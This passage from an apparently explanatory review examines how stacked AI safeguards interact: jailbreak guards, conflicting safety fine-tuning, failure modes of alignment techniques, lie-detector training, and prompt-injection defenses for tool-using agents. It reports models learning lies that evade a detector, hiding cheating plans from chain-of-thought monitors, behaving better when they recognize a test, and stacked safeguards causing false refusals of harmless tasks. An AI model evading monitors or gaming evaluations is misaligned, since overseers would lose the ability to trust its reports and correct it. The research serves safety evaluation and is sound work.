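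The grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses. A second grader counted 167 of these as successful attacks. Treating all 240 as failed attacks would have lowered every attack success rate except the guard's by 7 to 9 percentage points under the main attack.

One of the researchers then labeled 618 responses by hand, most of which had been difficult to grade automatically, and counted 494 successes, compared with 402 under the automated labels. The main conclusion still held. With the human labels, the control correlation fell to 0.594, but no pair without the guard exceeded it.

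### When perfect correlation means no protection

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of the shared prompts, so they had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with the undefended model. An evaluator who left the undefended model out of the comparison would wrongly conclude that the two safeguards had the same blind spot. The middle-layer probe and the token-anomaly statistic changed few responses.

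A high block rate can be equally misleading. On the Llama model, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results still had a correlation of 0.965 with the undefended model's, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

These comparisons come from a single run, so there is no estimate of how much the results would vary between runs. They also depend on the filters' thresholds. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the adjustable safeguards to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, and stricter settings might have revealed differences between them.

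### The assembled stack and its ambiguous gap

The researchers predicted each stack's attack success rate (ASR) by counting the requests for which the attack had succeeded against every safeguard in the stack when each was tested alone. They then attacked the whole stack and compared the measured ASR with the prediction.

| Stack | Best member alone | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
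| Six, without the guard | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Both probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Token-anomaly statistic and aggregator | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The six-member stack's exact ASR was 0.573, compared with a predicted 0.473. This gap and the gaps for the four pairs are statistically significant. The six-member stack also did worse than predicted on Llama, with an ASR of 0.063 compared with a predicted 0.013. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps to interactions between the safeguards.

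However, a gap like this could arise without any interaction, because the attack does not find every vulnerable request on every run. Each run against the undefended Vicuna model succeeds on 74% of requests, and two runs have a correlation of 0.62, so the correlation formula gives 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67% of requests on which both succeed. If we treated the two runs as tests of two safeguards, we would predict an ASR of 0.67 for the "stack", but the real ASR would still be 0.74. This gap of 0.07 is similar to the gaps for the four pairs, which range from 0.067 to 0.087.

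The six-member prediction has the same problem, with more chances for a run to miss something. Bliss independence, which uses only the average ASRs, predicts about 0.64 for that stack, so the measured 0.573 is slightly better than it predicts.

The attack also finds different prompts when it faces different safeguards, which can make a safeguard look more harmful than it is. On Llama, the attack success rate was 15% with no safeguards and 50% with the perturbation aggregator. When the researchers sent the prompts found against the aggregator to the undefended model, 42% succeeded, compared with 53% behind the aggregator. Most of the increase therefore came from stronger prompts, and the remaining difference could be chance.

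An evaluator could test the six-member stack for interference by sending each prompt that beat it to every member separately. If a member reliably blocks a prompt on its own but the stack lets it through, something in the stack has stopped that member from working.

### False refusals are clearer evidence

The comparison is simpler for harmless requests because they involved no search, and Alotaibi and Ahmed used the same 100 requests in every condition. For 60 of them, at least one safeguard caused a refusal when tested alone, which gives the predicted false refusal rate of 0.60. If the safeguards did not affect each other, the stack should have refused exactly those 60. It refused 83, including 23 that were not refused under any single safeguard.

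The most plausible cause of the extra 23 is interaction between the safeguards. The refusal-priming prompt changes the model's instructions and the aggregator changes the user's prompt, so together they can produce refusals that neither would produce alone. Both also change the activations that the probes read. Shared failures cannot explain the extra 23, because the prediction of 60 comes from counting individual requests and so already allows for any overlap. Small changes in the model's output are also unlikely to explain them, because only 6.3% of responses differed at all when the researchers repeated identical attack prompts.

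Someone with only the average refusal rates could have missed this. If the members' refusals were independent, their separate rates would predict 81 refusals, close to the 83 that occurred. But because their refusals overlap, the total should have been only 60. The interaction added 23 refusals, slightly more than the 21 that the overlap removed.

A larger sample of 400 harmless requests gave a similar result, with a predicted false refusal rate of 0.90 and a measured rate of 0.995. This kind of interaction makes the stack stricter, so it would probably also stop some more attacks. It therefore probably doesn't explain why the stack's ASR was higher than predicted.

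### Old models and one dominant guard

The experiment gives limited information about current systems because both chat models are small and date from 2023, all the attacks used a single message, and none used prompt injection. On Vicuna, one safeguard provided almost all of the protection, and most of the others did not hinder the attack.

Even the guard's strength depended on the attack. In a second attack, a language model rewrote the requests after reading the target's replies. Its ASR against the guard was 0.19, compared with 0.03 for the first attack, even though it tried a median of 24 prompts per request instead of 720. The second attack could make the request itself look harmless, while the first attack's framing sentences still looked like an attempt to break the rules. The pairs again showed no clear excess over the control, so that finding does not depend on one search method.

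On Llama, the undefended model resisted most attacks, and the control correlation became too unstable to use. After two runs it was 0.504, higher than for any pair of safeguards, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. A third run lowered the average to 0.304, and eight pairs then exceeded it. An evaluator needs safeguards that fail fairly often to measure whether they fail together, so this method works worst on stacks that rarely fail, which are the ones developers would most like to deploy.

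Attackers choose their inputs to defeat the safeguards, so a correlation between the safeguards' failures measured with one attack may not hold for the next.

### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Experiments can't yet measure failures that would occur only in much more capable models. In October 2025, Dung and Mai instead used conceptual analysis to look for weaknesses that techniques for aligning such models might share. They considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

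- Developers are unwilling to pay its cost.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- AI systems collude.
- Narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer is no easier than producing one.
- Alignment training generalizes in dangerous ways.

They then judged whether each condition would threaten each of seven techniques.

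| Technique | Basic idea | Failure modes (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Train on people's ratings of answers | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Train on another model's ratings, based on written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Use a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model | 6 |
| AI debate | Have two models argue before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
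| Representation engineering | Find and change activations linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | Have people divide hard tasks among weaker AIs, then train on the results | 2 |

The first three techniques share five failure modes, which suggests that combining them would give less protection than three independent techniques would. Debate and representation engineering share only one, dangerous generalization, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. Dangerous generalization threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

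This kind of analysis can identify a common cause of failure before anyone has built an attack or a model that would expose it. Researchers can also use it to decide which combinations to test first. But it doesn't give a correlation, because it doesn't estimate how often each condition will occur or how often a technique will fail when it does. Two techniques with no listed weakness in common might still share one that nobody has thought of.

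Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of their judgments are unsettled. In their table, for example, they mark iterated amplification as safe from deceptive models and collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both.

A real shared weakness may still cause few shared failures. Four of Knight and Leveson's programs contained the cosine mistake, which made each of them fail between 71 and 206 times in a million tests, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Listing each technique's weaknesses also doesn't show whether applying one technique would damage another. Dung and Mai treat compatibility as a separate question. They expect the first three techniques and representation engineering to be easy to combine because they all fit the usual way of training language models.

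## Can safety training weaken a model's other safeguards?

Safety training can weaken other safeguards by undoing the effects of earlier training or by making a monitor or a safety test less reliable. Several training techniques change the same weights, so a later one can overwrite what an earlier one achieved, even though Dung and Mai expect these techniques to combine easily. In experiments, this overwriting happens often but irregularly, and the order of training matters.

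### How much of an earlier gain survives

Developers often have to retrain a model after release, for example to make a safety-trained model forget someone's private data. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng and colleagues measured how this later training affects earlier protection. They tested six open Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, using two training methods for each of three risks.

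| Method | Target | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Safety | Trains on pairs of safe and unsafe answers |
| CAT | Safety | Trains the model to stay safe while an algorithm distorts the numerical form of its input |
| RMU | Privacy | Scrambles the model's internal representation of the material it should forget |
| NPO | Privacy | Trains the model to treat that material as a bad answer |
| Unbias | Fairness | Makes the model unlearn stereotyped associations |
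| Task-vector editing | Fairness | Works out how biased training would change the weights, then subtracts that change |

The researchers tried every ordered pair of methods that target different risks, 24 pairs per model and 144 in total. They first taught every model facts about fictitious authors so that the privacy methods had something to remove.

They measured the earlier method's target risk at the start, after the earlier method, and after both. The relative regression rate is the share of the earlier method's gain that the later method reverses:

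relative regression rate = (risk after both − risk after the earlier method) / (starting risk − risk after the earlier method)

A rate of 0 means the whole gain survives, and a rate of 1 means the risk returns to its starting level. A negative rate means the later method reduced the earlier risk further. On the small Llama model, DPO cut harmful responses from 65.35% to 46.70%, and applying RMU afterwards raised them to 52.48%. The rate is (52.48 − 46.70) / (65.35 − 46.70) = 0.31, so RMU reversed 31% of DPO's gain.

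Meng and colleagues call a pair a conflict if the later method lowers its own target risk but raises the risk that the earlier method targeted. They found 57 conflicts among the 144 pairs. Any increase counts, so some conflicts are trivial. In 19 of the 57, the later method reversed less than 5% of the earlier method's gain, while in ten it reversed at least half. The worst case was on the smaller Gemma model, where DPO cut harmful responses from 57% to 41% and Unbias then raised them to 54%.

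The researchers trained each pair only once, so another run might turn a small conflict into a small improvement. Even RMU's increase of 5.78 percentage points is only about 23 of the 404 test prompts. Patterns that recur across models are more convincing. In each of its 12 tests, which covered six models and both fairness methods, CAT reversed between 19% and 72% of the earlier fairness gain. The other three methods weakened fairness in 18 of 36 tests, as we would expect if they raised or lowered it at random. But CAT's learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was 200 times as high as DPO's, so the size of its updates may matter more than their purpose.

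### The same two methods in either order

On the small Llama model, the regression rate shows a conflict between DPO and RMU in only one order. The rate is 0.31 when RMU follows DPO. It is −0.06 when DPO follows RMU, because DPO slightly reduced the privacy risk that RMU had already lowered. The full results give less clear support for applying RMU first. In the table, privacy risk is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the model can still complete the answers it should have forgotten.

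| Training | Harmful responses | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65.4% | 0.704 |
| DPO alone | 46.7% | 0.701 |
| RMU alone | 63.9% | 0.072 |
| DPO, then RMU | 52.5% | 0.066 |
| RMU, then DPO | 55.5% | 0.036 |

Applying RMU before DPO produces no "conflict", but it ends with more harmful responses than the reverse order, 55.5% compared with 52.5%. The regression rate doesn't capture this because it measures only the risk that the earlier method targeted. DPO lowered harmful responses by 18.7 points on the original model, but by only 8.3 points on the model that already had RMU. RMU seems to have made DPO less effective. It can't have erased DPO's protection, because DPO was applied last.

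Both orders do worse than DPO alone on harmful responses, so adding RMU causes a reversal either way. On privacy, both orders improve on RMU alone. A developer who needs both methods therefore has to choose between somewhat better safety and somewhat better privacy. To show that trade-off, an evaluator has to report the final level of every risk for both orders, as well as the regression rate.

A result for one model may not hold for another. NPO after DPO reversed 70% of the safety gain on the smaller Gemma model, but on the larger one it cut harmful responses further, from 27% to 14%. Size may not explain the difference, because the two models also belong to different generations of Gemma.

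### Opposing changes inside the model

Meng and colleagues suspected that later training reverses particular changes in a model's activations. To find the changes related to safety, they averaged the activations at each layer for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and treated the difference between the two averages as a "risk direction". They kept a direction only if pushing the activations along it made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. They found directions for privacy and fairness in a similar way.

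The researchers then checked which layers each safeguard relied on. For DPO, for example, they reset a layer's activations along the risk direction to their pre-DPO values and left everything else alone. If the model became more inclined to comply, DPO's protection depended partly on the change at that layer.

They then checked whether the later method pushed the activations back. Suppose the earlier method shifts a prompt's activations along the risk direction by *a*, and the later method shifts them by *b*. The researchers calculated:

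directional compatibility = sum of (*a* × *b*) / sum of *a*²

The sums cover all test prompts and, usually, the layers that support both safeguards. The result is negative if the later method mostly opposes the earlier shift, and −1 if it exactly cancels it. For DPO followed by RMU on the small Llama model, it was −1.69. In the reverse order it was 0.39, so the two shifts reinforced each other.

Across 11 selected pairs, the compatibility measure was negative in all eight where the earlier protection weakened and positive in the other three. But its size poorly predicted how much protection was lost. NPO after DPO on the smaller Gemma model scored only −0.05, yet it reversed 70% of DPO's gain. CAT after NPO on the larger Qwen model scored −1.32 but reversed less than 5% of NPO's gain. An evaluator therefore can't use this measure in place of testing the model's behavior.

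The researchers also tried to prevent the damage by adding a penalty during the later training whenever the activations moved against the earlier shift. The model was still free to change in other directions. In all six conflicts they tested, the earlier protection survived in full or improved, while the later method kept at least about 97% of its gain. With DPO followed by RMU, the regression rate fell from 0.31 to −0.05, equivalent to a harmful response rate of about 46% instead of 52%.

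This is better evidence for the proposed cause than the compatibility scores, because blocking the opposing shifts also prevented the loss of protection. However, all six conflicts came from the 11 pairs the researchers had already analyzed. They also compared the penalty only with ordinary training, so a simpler remedy, such as mixing some of the original safety examples into the later training, might work just as well.

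### Side effects of a single safeguard

*One Risk Down, Another Up* found that a single safeguard often changes risks it wasn't designed to reduce, which can help an evaluator decide which risks to measure when testing a pair of safeguards. Meng and colleagues assessed nine kinds of risk, including toxic text, stereotyping, privacy leaks and refusals of harmless requests. They trained 18 of the 32 protected models themselves and got the other 14 from the safeguards' developers.

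Some side effects appeared only under stronger tests. A model could seem safe when the researchers asked it directly for private information, but leak more than before when they used a data-extraction attack. An evaluator who uses only easy prompts might therefore conclude that an earlier protection had survived later training when it had not.

The researchers also checked whether any extra training would have had the same effect. In four cases where a safeguard had increased another risk, they gave the original model a similar amount of ordinary fine-tuning, and that risk did not increase. Tests of pairs need the same control, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safety training. For example, before attributing the loss of DPO's protection to RMU, an evaluator should give another copy of the DPO-trained model as much harmless training as RMU involved. If that copy loses just as much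 protection, the cause is DPO's fragility rather than anything specific to RMU.

### Predicting conflicts before training

*Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Szyller and Asokan, 2022) found similar conflicts in image classifiers when it combined methods for proving who owns a model, protecting its training data and resisting manipulated images. One way to prove ownership is a watermark, in which the owner trains the model to give chosen labels to 100 unusual images. The owner can then identify a stolen copy by checking whether it gives the same labels.

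The watermark works only if the model memorizes those 100 images. Differentially private training protects the people in the data by limiting how much a model can learn from any single example. When the researchers combined the two on a set of photos in ten categories, the model's accuracy on the watermark images fell from 97% to 12%, barely better than guessing.

Adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist small deliberate changes to an image, had the opposite problem. The watermark survived at 97%, but accuracy on manipulated images fell from 82% to 65%, a drop that a test of the watermark alone would have missed.

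These results are more reliable than those from a single training run. Szyller and Asokan trained more than 1,000 models, including ten for each pair of methods. For each measure, they set a threshold for how large a loss would count as a conflict. They used equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small enough to ignore. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which could just mean there was too little data.

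Using private training for the main data and ordinary training for the watermark images partly resolved the watermark conflict. Watermark accuracy recovered to 67% on the photos and to at least 97% on two simpler sets of images. But it is unclear whether the model keeps its original privacy guarantee, since part of its training was not private.

The watermark and private training conflict for a reason that someone could have worked out in advance. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, turned this kind of reasoning into a method called Def\Con. It sorts safeguards by whether they act before, during or after training, and applies two rules:

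- If two safeguards act at the same stage, expect a conflict only if the later one changes the whole model or dataset.
- If they act at different stages, expect a conflict only if the earlier one relies on a weakness that the later one removes.

Duddu and colleagues tested the rules on 30 previously unstudied pairs, and 27 of the predictions were correct. Always predicting "no conflict" would have been right 22 times, because 22 of the pairs had no conflict. The rules raised no false alarms, but they predicted only five of the eight conflicts. The researchers compared them with a simpler rule, that safeguards conflict whenever they act at the same stage. That rule predicted none of the eight conflicts, and the researchers credit it with 18 correct predictions overall, although their own breakdown adds up to 16.

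One of the conflicts Def\Con missed was severe. The researchers gave a classifier adversarial training, then pruned it (removed some of its parameters) to get rid of hidden backdoors. Its accuracy on manipulated photos of faces was 37% with adversarial training alone and fell to zero after pruning. Def\Con checks whether one safeguard overwrites another only when both act at the same stage, and pruning happens after training.

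The rules would also predict too many conflicts when a language model goes through successive rounds of training. Because each round can change the whole model, the rules would predict a conflict for most of the 144 pairs in *Defenses at Odds*, but 57 actually conflicted. Duddu and colleagues left out the ten pairs in which both safeguards act during training, so their 90% success rate doesn't cover successive rounds of training. Def\Con can help an evaluator choose which pairs to test first, but pairs that it predicts won't conflict still need testing.

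### Order effects beyond safeguards

Ordinary maintenance can also damage a safeguard. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of three kinds of change to a model: correcting facts, unlearning hazardous knowledge, and compression, which makes a model cheaper to run. They applied each pair of changes in both orders and calculated two measures. The order-free error is how far the better order's score falls short of perfect. (The printed formula uses the worse order, but the results tables fit the better one.) The order sensitivity is the difference between the two orders' scores.

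In one test, the researchers corrected facts by fine-tuning and removed hazardous knowledge with a method called gradient difference. The corrections worked 99% of the time when they applied the two methods in one order but only 32% in the other. When the researchers used RMU instead of gradient difference, the corrections worked at least about 99% of the time in either order. RMU therefore does not generally disrupt other methods, even though it weakened DPO on the small Llama model.

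Compression deserves particular attention because developers compress nearly every model they deploy. When the researchers applied RMU and then compressed the model with GPTQ, it answered about 27% of multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When they compressed the model before applying RMU, it answered about 45% correctly. A safeguard that passes its tests on a full-size model may therefore work less well on the compressed version that users get.

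General tests of a model's abilities can miss these problems. With one combination of fact editing and compression, corrections worked 95% of the time when the two were applied in one order and 71% in the other, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were nearly the same. Meng and colleagues also found that MMLU scores changed little for most of their 144 pairs. This shows that the training had not broadly damaged the models, but MMLU does not measure whether their protections survived.

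### A combination that covered more attacks

Some methods make up for each other's weaknesses. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out text about topics related to biological threats. They then trained some of the models with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful material. The table summarizes the results of two kinds of attack, used separately and together.

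| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model further on the missing topic | Resists | Fails | Resists |
| Put the relevant information in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Do both | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Filtering held up through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Circuit breaking failed quickly even when the extra training used unrelated Wikipedia articles. But a filtered model could still use information that someone gave it. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions, each accompanied by the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Filtered models did well, while models with circuit breaking often failed to use the information provided.

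Filtering and circuit breaking together also protected the model better than either did alone against prompts containing example questions and answers, and against attacks that altered its activations. O'Brien and colleagues did not compare these results with a null model such as Bliss independence, so the results show wider coverage but not necessarily synergy.

Filtering and circuit breaking probably work well together because circuit breaking has little to overwrite. Filtering keeps knowledge out of a model, and later training can't restore that knowledge unless the training data includes the relevant material. DPO only changes how a model uses knowledge it still has, and further training can change that again. If this explanation is right, evaluators should worry most about safeguards that suppress a dangerous ability without removing it.

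The combined attack shows the limit of this approach. Further training defeats circuit breaking, and information in the prompt replaces what filtering removed, so the stack can fail even if neither safeguard interferes with the other. An evaluator who tested the two attacks only separately would have overestimated the stack's protection.

Training filtered models on false information about biological threats often raised their scores on tests of hazardous knowledge, although O'Brien and colleagues had expected it to protect the models further. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models better at guessing the answers to biology questions without teaching them the facts. This is plausible because such tests can be easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46% on the original version of one test, which is why the researchers used stricter versions.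 Training can therefore change both the risk and what a test of that risk measures.

### Training against a lie detector

Training can also make a monitor less useful. A developer with a good lie detector may want to use it during training to discourage the model from lying, but the model may instead learn to tell lies that the detector misses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) investigates when this happens.

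They created about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector, which reads the activations in the middle layer of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They then simulated human raters who prefer a convincing lie to the truth unless the detector flags it, scoring an undetected lie 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point, and a detected lie −1 point. Finally, they trained the model on the resulting preferences.

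These scores still reward successful lying. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, the average lie scores 2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t* points, which is more than the truth's 1 point only if *t* is below one third. If the detector catches more than a third of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately scores lower than an honest one, so lying raises the score only if the model can find lies that the detector tends to miss.

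Whether a model learned to evade the detector depended heavily on the training method. With GRPO, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores, some models ended up lying in more than 85% of their answers while evading the detector. With DPO, which uses a fixed set of answers, the figure stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. GRPO gives a model far more opportunity to discover what the detector misses.

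GRPO could also produce honest models if the detector caught enough lies, or if a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its original behavior. But a more sensitive detector also flags more truthful answers. It caught about 35% of lies when the researchers set it to flag almost no truthful answers, and to catch 99.8% of lies, it had to flag up to a quarter of truthful answers. A developer who chooses a lenient setting to avoid false alarms therefore makes it easier for the model to learn to evade the detector.

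The detector read the original model's activations, even when it assessed answers from the newly trained model. The experiment therefore shows that training can favor lies this detector misses, but not that the new model learned to disguise its own activations. Such disguise would be a separate problem for a probe that reads the deployed model.

Training can also weaken monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. According to Cundy and Gleave, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalized a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a task, and the reasoning changed in ways that avoided triggering the monitor. After such training, fewer alerts might mean that the model cheats less, or only that it has stopped writing down its plans.

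To tell these apart, an evaluator needs a measure of misbehavior that doesn't depend on the monitor. Cundy and Gleave used another language model, GPT-4o, to check each answer against the background facts, and it agreed with human judgments 91% of the time. With such labels, the evaluator can measure how often the model misbehaves and what share of the misbehavior the monitor catches, before and after training. If the model misbehaves less but the monitor also catches a smaller share, the training has improved one safeguard and weakened another. Keeping a second monitor out of training also helps, although it may share the first one's blind spots.

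### When a model recognizes the test

Training may also affect whether a model notices that someone is testing it. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing their own goals. The training coincided with more awareness of being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will seem safer than it is.

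Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test and misbehaves in 10% of all other tasks. If it detects 20% of an evaluator's tests, the measured rate of misbehavior is 8%. If training raises that share to 60%, the measured rate falls to 4%, even though the model behaves as before in real use.

This can also distort a comparison of safeguards. If the evaluator takes the usual four measurements for the training and an output filter, the two conditions that include the training will look safer than they are, and the evaluator may credit the training with protection that users will not get. Repeating the comparison with tasks that look more like ordinary use would help show how much of the improvement is real. If the training's benefit shrinks as the tests become harder to recognize, test awareness is a likely reason.

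## Do safeguards placed around a model interfere with one another?

Safeguards placed around a model don't change its weights, but they can interfere with one another because they share text, tools and memory. A text cleaner may delete something that an action checker needs, or a filter may alter a file name before a tool receives it. In experiments with tool-using agents, such conflicts sometimes let more attacks through, but often they stopped the agent from doing its job, which can make the combined safeguards look safer than they are.

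### Thirteen safeguards around one agent

Chen and colleagues tested 13 safeguards against prompt injection. Nine change or filter the text that the model reads, one limits the available tools, one checks each action the agent proposes, and two clean the text that tools return. Using up to four of them in any order would allow 19,045 configurations. The researchers picked five stacks of four that together included every safeguard, rather than following a formal reduced design. They then tested those stacks and every smaller one they could make by removing members without changing the order. The 66 configurations they tested were the undefended agent, the 13 single safeguards, and 52 stacks of two to four.

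The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash in all 66 configurations. Each configuration went through the same 40 harmless tasks, plus 240 attacked runs that covered six styles of injected instruction. Follow-up experiments brought the total to 26,222 runs.

Adding a second safeguard usually improved security little and made the agent much less useful. In 13 pairs, one safeguard changed text and the other limited tools or checked actions. On average, the attack success rate of these pairs was only 0.5 percentage points lower than that of their safer member, while their completion rate on harmless tasks was 16 points lower than that of their more useful member. In 13 pairs of text safeguards, the attack success rate was 0.3 points lower and the completion rate 19.8 points lower. Comparing each pair with the better of two noisy results makes the pairs look slightly worse than they are, but this could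 hardly explain such large drops in task completion.

Some pairs of safeguards nearly stopped the agent from working. The agent completed 26 of the 40 tasks with only PIGuard, which blocks suspected injections, and 29 with only a cleaner called CommandSans, but four with both.

Adding a safeguard could also make attacks more successful. With delimiters and CommandSans, 5 of 240 attacks succeeded. When the researchers added SecInfer, which uses extra model calls to check content, 24 succeeded, and completed tasks fell from 33 to 20. This reversal is much larger than the one caused by the deleted delimiters and is unlikely to be due to chance. Its cause is unknown because SecInfer was not one of the seven safeguards whose failures the researchers traced.

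### How a broken agent can look secure

The stack that completed only two harmless tasks combined four safeguards. Spotlighting marks outside text with a string of characters so that the model can recognize it. PromptArmor and CommandSans clean the text that tools return. TaskShield, the action checker, assesses whether each proposed action serves the user's request.

The last column of the table counts attacked runs in which the attack succeeded or the agent took any action that could change something, such as sending a message or editing a file. Such actions may be part of the user's own task.

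| Safeguards | Harmless tasks completed (of 40) | Attacks that succeeded (of 240) | Attacked runs with a state-changing action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 32 | 53.9% |
| Marker | 27 | 6 | 51.3% |
| PromptArmor | 29 | 22 | 40.9% |
| Action checker | 23 | 2 | 33.1% |
| CommandSans | 29 | 21 | 52.5% |
| Marker, PromptArmor and action checker | 23 | 1 | 20.0% |
| All four | 2 | 0 | 0.0% |

With all four safeguards, the agent did not send a message, change a file or make a payment in any of the 240 attacked runs. This combination stops attacks that require one of those actions, but it also stops users' tasks that require them. Adding CommandSans to the other three safeguards reduced the number of successful attacks by one and the number of completed tasks by 21.

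An agent without safeguards can get the same scores because it is incompetent. When the researchers ran a small Llama model without safeguards, it completed 2 of 40 harmless tasks and took no state-changing actions, and no attack succeeded. In one failed task, it wrote a plan in prose when the system needed a tool request in a fixed format.

The full stack lost more tasks than its safeguards' separate results can explain. The undefended agent completed 32 tasks. Used alone, the marker reduced that number by 5, PromptArmor by 3, the action checker by 9 and CommandSans by 3. Even if no two safeguards had broken the same task, the agent should still have completed 12 of those 32 tasks with the full stack, but it completed only two. This estimate assumes that no safeguard broke some tasks while rescuing others, which would hide part of its damage. The result was similar in a larger sample, where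 the agent completed 5 of 80 tasks with the full stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their stack's false refusals also exceeded what its safeguards' separate results would explain.

### Three ways the safeguards conflicted

Chen and colleagues compared what each safeguard received and passed on, and found three recurring problems: lost information, incompatible order and excessive scope. They traced the examples below with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

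An agent was asked to post an exact message to the Slack channel with the most members. A paraphrasing safeguard, which rewrites text to disrupt hidden instructions, changed "everybody" to "everyone" and "write" to "send", so the agent posted the wrong words. The action checker could not detect the change because it also received the rewritten request. Giving the original request to both the agent and the checker solved the problem.

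In the same task, the checker blocked the message because it lacked the membership lists that justified the choice of channel. It allowed the message once the researchers supplied the lists, and blocked it again when they removed only the lists. But the checker made the same mistake when it was the only safeguard, so this was a flaw in its design rather than an interaction between safeguards.

The order of the safeguards mattered in a task that required the agent to copy the title "Help me" into a file. CommandSans skips any text shorter than eight characters, so it would normally have skipped this seven-character title. But the marker ran first and added eight characters to each word, making the title 23 characters long. CommandSans then deleted "Help" as a suspicious command, and the agent wrote only "me". When the researchers ran CommandSans before the marker, the agent copied the title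 correctly, and did so again in three repeats.

A safeguard has excessive scope when it changes things it should leave alone. In another task, the marker added its characters to the file ID "3", and the file tool reported that no such file existed. The marker alone could have caused this failure, but it also interfered with CommandSans, which normally ignores purely numeric IDs but did not recognize the marked ID as one. In a test with two other IDs, exempting them from the marker solved both problems, while exempting them only from CommandSans did not help.

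### How many failures came from interactions?

Three of the researchers examined all 38 tasks that the agent had failed with the four-safeguard stack. They compared the full stack's record on each task with those of the single safeguards and smaller stacks.

| Cause of the failure | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The safeguards blocked the task together, though none did so alone | 18 |
| An earlier safeguard changed or removed information that a later one used | 12 |
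| One safeguard caused the same failure alone | 6 |
| Unclear | 2 |

The first two rows account for 30 of the 38 failures, or 79%. The most common visible symptom was a malformed tool request, often one that wasn't in the required format. In one case, the agent produced valid requests with each safeguard alone and an invalid one with all four.

The 79% figure is the researchers' judgment about one stack, which they chose because it had failed so badly. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not report how often they disagreed. They also had no category for tasks that the agent fails without any safeguards. The undefended agent failed eight tasks and the stack completed only two, so at least six of the stack's 38 failures were on tasks that the undefended agent also failed. These may be the six that the researchers attributed to a single safeguard, but the published counts don't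 show this.

### Repairing the connections

The repairs provide stronger evidence that interactions caused much of the damage. In the four-safeguard stack, Chen and colleagues recorded where each piece of cleaned text came from, without changing the safeguards' order or blocking rules. Completed tasks rose from 2 to 14 of 40, and still no attack succeeded. The agent also resumed state-changing actions in 12.5% of attacked runs.

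Without interference, we would expect the stack to complete 12 tasks if its safeguards broke entirely different ones, and up to 23 if their failures overlapped. The repaired stack falls within that range, so this one change may have removed most of the interference. However, it still completed fewer than half as many tasks as delimiters and the tool filter did as a pair, so repairing a conflict doesn't show that every safeguard in the stack is worth keeping.

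The researchers then wrote 11 rules based on what they had learned, such as preserving the user's original request and protecting file IDs from rewriting. They gave the rules to a coding agent and asked it to repair six pairs of safeguards that they had not used to develop the rules. The share of harmless tasks completed rose from 67% to 100%. When the agent had only the safeguards' source code, the share rose to 85%. In that test, the agent also reduced the completion rate to 71% for one pair that had already worked perfectly.

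No attack succeeded against the repaired pairs in the scored runs, but none had succeeded against the original pairs either. The test shows that the repairs restored usefulness, but it can't show whether they weakened security. To find that out, an evaluator would need attacks that sometimes succeed against the pairs.

### Attacks written for a particular stack

Chen and colleagues ran 100 attacks written for the four-safeguard stack and 100 written for the stack with only delimiters and the tool filter. Eight attacks in each set succeeded against the stack they were written for. Against the undefended agent, 14 of the first set and 18 of the second succeeded, so both stacks provided some protection.

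The equal scores don't prove that the two stacks are equally secure. Each faced different attacks, and with only 100 runs, an observed ASR of 8% is compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 15%. With the larger stack, the agent took no state-changing actions in the main test but took them in 39% of these runs, compared with 31% for the pair. Its inactivity in the main test was therefore not dependable protection.

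The researchers also had another model search for attacks, using feedback from up to five attempts per task. They limited the search to tasks that the agent could complete with every stack tested, so that they would not mistake a broken agent for a secure one. The search succeeded on one of ten tasks against each of the two stacks. Many of the attacks it found looked like ordinary task data, such as changed billing details or contact links, rather than commands that a filter might recognize.

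### The same guardrails around different models

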